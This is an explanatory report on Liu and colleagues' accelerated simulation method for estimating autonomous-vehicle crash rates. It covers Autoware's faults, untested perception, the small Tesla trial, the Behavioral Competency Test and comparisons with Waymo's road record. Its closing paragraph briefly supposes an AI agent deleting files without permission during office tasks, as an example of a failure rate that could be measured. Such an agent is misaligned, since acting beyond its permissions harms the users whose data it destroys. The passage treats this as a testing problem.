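At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes froze when an entering vehicle edged slightly into its path. Autoware planned a new route around the vehicle, then hit a software error. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. The group reported the problem to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

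Autoware also failed to anticipate drivers who ignored its right of way. It reacted only after the other vehicle had entered its path, which led to several crashes, especially at roundabouts.

The remaining fault occurred during a left turn on green. Autoware stopped in the middle of the intersection because it predicted that a vehicle on the cross street would run a red light. Its prediction software did not take traffic lights into account.

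Only the freeze is strong evidence for the group's claim, because a tester writing scenarios by hand would have had little reason to try that exact arrangement of vehicles. The Autoware manual already listed the traffic-light fault as a known limitation, though the testers found it without using any knowledge of the software. A scripted test could also have found the right-of-way problem, since Autoware failed 55 of 74 predefined cases in which a vehicle merged into a roundabout.

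The freeze also matters for the crash rate, because in 2025 the group excluded laps in which the simulation or the AV behaved abnormally, such as when the AV got stuck. The estimate therefore describes how often Autoware crashes when it does not get stuck. A car stuck in a roundabout is itself a hazard, and another vehicle might later have hit it. The group does not report how many laps it excluded, so the effect on the estimate is unknown. The 2026 papers neither restate nor withdraw the exclusion, but it probably still applies, since the number of laps, the computing time and the crash rate are all unchanged.

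### Dangers that nobody modelled

The freeze came from an unforeseen combination of a roundabout, an entering vehicle and the AV's own software, all of which the simulation already contained. Random traffic can produce huge numbers of such combinations, and the method is well suited to finding them. It cannot find a danger that depends on something missing from the simulation, such as a patrol car blocking a lane. Such a run has zero probability in the NDE, so it will never occur even when dangerous events are made 3,000 times more frequent. The estimate also remains formally unbiased, because bias is measured against the NDE.

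Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has explained why missing dangers might matter even if each is extremely rare. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), he argued that developers may never reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them, because the real world may hold too many different surprises. He was criticizing this approach to AV development in general, before Liu's 2021 and 2023 methods were published.

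Suppose, for illustration, that an AV meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles on average, or about 1,000 times in 10 million miles. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, all equally common, the AV will meet each kind about ten times over that distance, and the developer can fix nearly all of them. If there are a million equally common kinds, almost every surprise will be of a new kind, and fixing all 1,000 would remove only about 0.1% of the danger.

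How far this applies to Liu's method depends on the kind of surprise. If the surprises are rare arrangements of ordinary vehicles, accelerated traffic can find them sooner. At a speed-up of 1,000, an arrangement that occurs once in 10 million miles would appear about once in 10,000 miles, provided the surrogate rates it as dangerous. Scripted tests would include it only if someone had already thought of it, and road tests would encounter it only at its natural rate. Liu's group can also fairly say that no test before deployment can include a hazard that nobody has imagined, and that its method can use better traffic models as they become available.

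Adding the missing elements would make the test better at finding faults, even if nobody knew how common those elements are. A tester could simulate a closed lane and a patrol car and see what the AV does. But to include the result in a crash rate, the tester would need to know how often drivers meet that situation and how the people around them behave when they do. For rare events, those data are the scarcest.

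## Do the results carry over to real vehicles, certification and other AI?

A crash rate from Liu's method applies only to the parts of the AV included in the test. The crash-rate tests in the group's 2023, 2025 and 2026 papers covered the software that plans the car's movements and, on the test track, the machinery that carries out the plan. They did not cover perception, the software that turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the road.

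### Testing without perception

In the 2023 track tests, the car received the virtual vehicles' positions with an average delay of 33 milliseconds and located itself using high-precision satellite signals and a detailed map. For the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues again bypassed the perception software and gave Autoware the true position of every object, both in simulation and on the track.

The track tests are still more realistic than simulation, because a real car takes time to brake and never follows its planned path exactly. In 2023, Feng and colleagues estimated a crash rate under these conditions. In a later demonstration at Mcity, Liu and colleagues drove "multiple test laps" and saw crashes like those in simulation, including one in which Autoware had a green light and hit a virtual car running a red one. They don't report the number of laps or a crash rate, so the test cannot confirm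 the crash rate from simulation.

Perfect information probably makes an AV look safer than it is. In the 2026 competency test, Autoware started braking within 0.1 seconds of another car's first sideways movement in all 108 cut-in runs. Software that has to detect and track the car with its own sensors would probably take longer, and most of these runs began with only 0.3 to 2.2 seconds to a collision.

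Suppose an AV's planning causes 0.5 crashes per million miles and its perception causes another 1. A test that leaves out perception errors would give an estimate approaching 0.5, a third of the true rate. The omission may matter little for Autoware, whose planning alone causes so many crashes, but perception errors could cause most of a good AV's crashes.

The omission fits the group's stated aim. Liu and colleagues want to measure "behavioral safety", meaning whether an AV that works as designed makes safe decisions in traffic. They assign perception errors and sensor failures to a different branch of testing. This division is reasonable for an AV with separate modules, provided that someone does the other tests and nobody treats the measured crash rate as a forecast of crashes on real roads.

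### The gap between simulation and road

Liu and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges, particularly for the crash-rate test. They attribute it to simulated sensor data that may not be faithful enough and simulated people who may not behave like real ones. They propose improving the sensor data with NVIDIA's Omniverse, software for building detailed virtual scenes, and Cosmos, a set of world models. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to generate what happens next in a scene, often as video. They hope world models will also help simulate human driving over long periods, but expect closing both gaps to take further research.

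The equipment at Mcity can add virtual vehicles to the image from the car's front camera. The group says it can also feed these images to the AV to test the whole system, but the papers describe this only for camera images. The car's lidar and radar would still detect an empty road, so an AV that compares its sensors would get conflicting data.

In October 2024, Mcity announced a project with NVIDIA and the non-profit research organization MITRE to build a full simulation of its test track for AV developers and researchers, according to Michigan Engineering's *Mcity opens for remote testing of autonomous vehicle technologies*. Two years later, Liu and colleagues still describe sensor simulation as a possible extension of their method, in the same words they used in 2025, and report no crash rate obtained with simulated sensors.

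### End-to-end driving systems

In a modular AV, the perception software sends the planner a list of objects, and a tester can insert virtual vehicles into that list. An end-to-end driving system uses a learned model to turn sensor data into driving decisions without such a list, so the tester has to generate data for every sensor, many times a second. The simulation must also run in a closed loop, meaning that the AV's actions change the sensor data it receives next. Replaying a recording is not enough, because if the AV swerves, the next images must show the road from its new position.

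Flaws in those images can raise or lower the crash rate. A network might brake for a flickering shadow that no real camera would record, or recognize a clean, computer-generated pedestrian more easily than a real one in a dark coat. How realistic the images look to a person is therefore a poor guide. A better check would be to simulate moments from recorded drives and see whether the AV makes the same decisions with the simulated data as with the real data.

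Realistic images would solve only part of the problem, because the method also has to make failures more frequent. Write m for the manoeuvres of the background vehicles and a for everything that affects how the scene looks, such as glare, dirt and paint colour. In natural traffic, the probability of a run is

P(m, a) = P(m) × P(a | m)

The current method changes only the manoeuvres, so in accelerated traffic the probability would be

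q(m, a) = q(m) × P(a | m)

The appearance term cancels in the likelihood weight, leaving P(m) / q(m). The estimate stays unbiased if each appearance is as common in the simulation as on real roads, but the method doesn't make confusing appearances more common.

Suppose an AV fails to detect one in 10,000 pale trailers against a bright sky. A surrogate model that uses only positions and speeds would predict that the AV will brake safely, so the crash stays as rare in testing as in natural traffic. Some such failures would become more frequent as a side effect, since testing software that adds cut-ins also adds cut-ins by cars that are hard to see. To make the rest more frequent, a tester would need to know how often each kind of glare or dirt occurs, and would need a surrogate that predicts which ones cause this particular AV to miss objects.

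### The Tesla test

The only commercial system in these papers is Tesla's Full Self-Driving, version 12.5.5, which Liu and colleagues tested in a Model 3 using the car's own sensors. One low robotic platform carried a dummy car that turned left across the Tesla's path, and another carried a dummy child that crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The Tesla travelled at about 20 mph and passed all ten cases, five of each type.

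Autoware did far worse in simulation, even with perfect information, colliding in 56% of left-turn runs and even more of the pedestrian runs. But ten cases provide little evidence about rarer failures. An AV that crashed in a quarter of such cases would pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. The group presents the test as a demonstration of feasibility, not a full assessment.

Liu and colleagues did not run the crash-rate test on the Tesla. They describe their whole approach as black-box testing, which requires no knowledge of the AV's internal workings. That description fits the ten set cases, in which the testers attached only a satellite positioning device to the car and sent it no data. But the crash-rate test involves too many vehicles for robotic platforms, so the tester has to send virtual traffic into the AV's software, as a list of objects or as sensor data. An independent tester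 would probably need the manufacturer's help to do that with a commercial car.

### The case for a national driving test

In October 2024, Liu called on the US government to develop a driving test that AVs would have to pass before using public roads, though he also mentioned a voluntary version. He wanted it to cover basic skills such as turning left without a green arrow, stopping at a stop sign and yielding to a small pedestrian, according to Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*. The US then had no federal regulations specifically for self-driving vehicles. Companies certified their own vehicles, and the government investigated only after serious incidents. Liu pointed out that Europe and China already had third-party tests.

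Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long complained that federal regulation impedes innovation. Liu responds that a company ready for large-scale deployment should find a basic test easy, and that passing it would reduce resistance from cities. He also argues that the lack of a federal testing framework creates uncertainty that is delaying the technology. He accepts that no test could prevent all crashes.

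An advantage of a minimum test is that it does not depend on an accurate crash rate. A car that often hits pedestrians should not be on the road, whatever its exact crash rate. A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. An examiner who sees a person yield to one pedestrian can reasonably expect that person to yield at the next crossing, but Liu's own group warns that AVs fail unpredictably, even in routine driving. Liu also has a professional interest in the proposal because he directs the facility that developed one such test.

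### Same score, different failures

The group's own version is the Behavioral Competency Test. Its 14 competencies cover crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes reported in the county around Ann Arbor in 2021. Autoware passed six of the 14 in both the 2025 and 2026 results, but not the same six. The table shows how many cases led to a collision in at least one of three runs.

| Competency | 2025 | 2026 |
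|---|---|---|
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 14 of 46 (fail) | 0 of 36 (pass) |
| Respond to a vehicle drifting over from the next lane | 7 of 46 (fail) | 0 of 36 (pass) |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 0 of 53 (pass) | 5 of 91 (fail) |
| Merge into a roundabout | 0 of 40 (pass) | 4 of 40 (fail) |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right | 39 of 72 (fail) | 3 of 72 (fail) |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 (fail) | 26 of 33 (fail) |

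Liu and colleagues do not explain the changes in the 2026 paper or its appendices. They did revise how they choose test cases. The software may also have changed, since neither paper gives a version number for Autoware.Universe. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if Autoware still failed cut-in cases at the 2025 rate, it would have about two chances in a million of passing 36 of them in a row.

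A regulator would need to know whether the car had improved or the test had become easier. If the software changed, the unchanged crash rate probably applies to the older version.

An AV fails the competency if it collides in any run, so its chance of passing depends heavily on the number of runs. An AV that collides in 1% of runs would have about a 20% chance of passing the 2025 left-turn test, which has 159 runs, but only a 6% chance of passing the 2026 version, which has 273.

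The pass rule also considers only collisions. The traffic-light test involves no other road users, so in practice the AV cannot fail it. Autoware chose correctly between stopping and going every time, but all 98 of its stops ended past the stop line, typically by about a metre. The group grades an overshoot of up to 1.2 metres as normal, and these grades do not affect whether the AV passes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test should include more scenarios on traffic law.

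### What "95% confidence" assumes

An AV that passes every case of a competency receives a certificate with a stated confidence level, 95% in the 2026 papers. Unlike the confidence interval around a crash rate, this level depends on an untested assumption about the cases.

A cut-in case is like a point on a map, with the starting distance on one axis and the difference in speed on the other. Liu and colleagues assume that an AV that passes at one point will very probably pass at every point within a certain radius. They write δ for the risk of a case, which depends on how hard the AV would have to brake, and set the radius to

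γ = 1/δ

Passing an easy case therefore counts as evidence for a larger area than passing a hard one. Their worked example sets the probability of a hidden failure inside that area to zero. Taken literally, their formula then gives 100% confidence for the area covered, however few cases the AV has passed. The 95% is presumably the share of the map these areas cover, but the papers do not show the calculation.

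Autoware's results cast doubt on the assumption. In the pedestrian test, it collided in 73% of high-risk runs, 89% of medium-risk runs and 78% of low-risk runs, so the easy cases were no safer than the hard ones. Results also varied between runs of the same case. In a case where a vehicle turned right, Autoware braked and avoided a collision in the first run but hit the vehicle without braking in the other two.

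These examples come from competencies that Autoware failed, so the assumption may hold better for an AV that passes everything. A tester could check this by running extra cases at random points between the ones the AV has passed.

### Safety cases and road records

A regulator could also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The standard UL 4600 provides methods for assessing an AV's safety case. Waymo's published approach to showing that its cars pose no unreasonable risk covers hazards from the system's design, behaviour and operation in service. Liu and colleagues object that this means examining the AV subsystem by subsystem, which does not suit an outside tester who treats it as a black box. They add that companies disclose little about their testing.

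Those are good reasons not to rely on a company's word alone, but a safety case can cover matters that the crash-rate test leaves out. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged the person about 20 feet. A lap in the crash-rate test ends when the AV crashes, so the test could not have revealed the dragging. A safety case could still include an independent crash-rate estimate, alongside separate evidence on perception, hardware and what the car does after a crash.

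The most direct evidence about real AVs comes from those already in service. Waymo has analyzed its own injury crashes, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has also published a study. In that study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that AV companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They could then compare AVs with human drivers, whose crashes they took from police records.

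Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often, which counts against the worry that other drivers will hit cautious AVs from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the vehicles they studied and warn that sorting reports by hand will not be sustainable as fleets grow.

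An AV's record on real roads includes the effects of perception, weather and human behaviour without needing a model of any of them. But it becomes available only after deployment, when a dangerous AV would already have hurt people, and it covers past versions of the software. Liu's method is meant to assess safety earlier.

The group does not compare any predicted crash rate with the same vehicle's road record in its 2023, 2025 or 2026 papers. Such a comparison now looks feasible. If a fleet crashed once per million miles, the 270 million driverless miles in Waymo's analysis would contain about 270 crashes, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%. The group would need Waymo's cooperation, the same definition of a crash for the prediction and the road record, and simulated traffic for the cities where the cars drive.

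### Other kinds of AI

Feng and colleagues suggest that dense reinforcement learning could help validate medical robots and aerospace systems, but they tested it only on driving. To estimate a failure rate elsewhere, a tester would need to know how often each situation occurs, recognize failures reliably and have a surrogate that roughly predicts what causes failures. A system that keeps aircraft apart might meet these conditions, since flight records show how aircraft move and a collision is unmistakable. A surgical robot would be harder to test, because harm may appear only weeks later.

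General AI models such as chatbots are a poorer fit. A developer can sample past conversations, but users change what they ask, and some look for prompts that cause harm, so there is no stable natural frequency to correct back to. Failures are also hard to recognize. If a model gives dangerous advice once in a million answers and an automatic grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, false alarms will outnumber real failures by 100 to 1. A smaller or older model could act as the surrogate, but it might miss failures that only the new model has.

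The method looks more promising for narrow questions, such as how often an AI agent deletes files without permission while doing a fixed set of office tasks. The tester can define how common each task is, and ordinary software can detect unauthorized deletions. The resulting rate would apply only to that mix of tasks.
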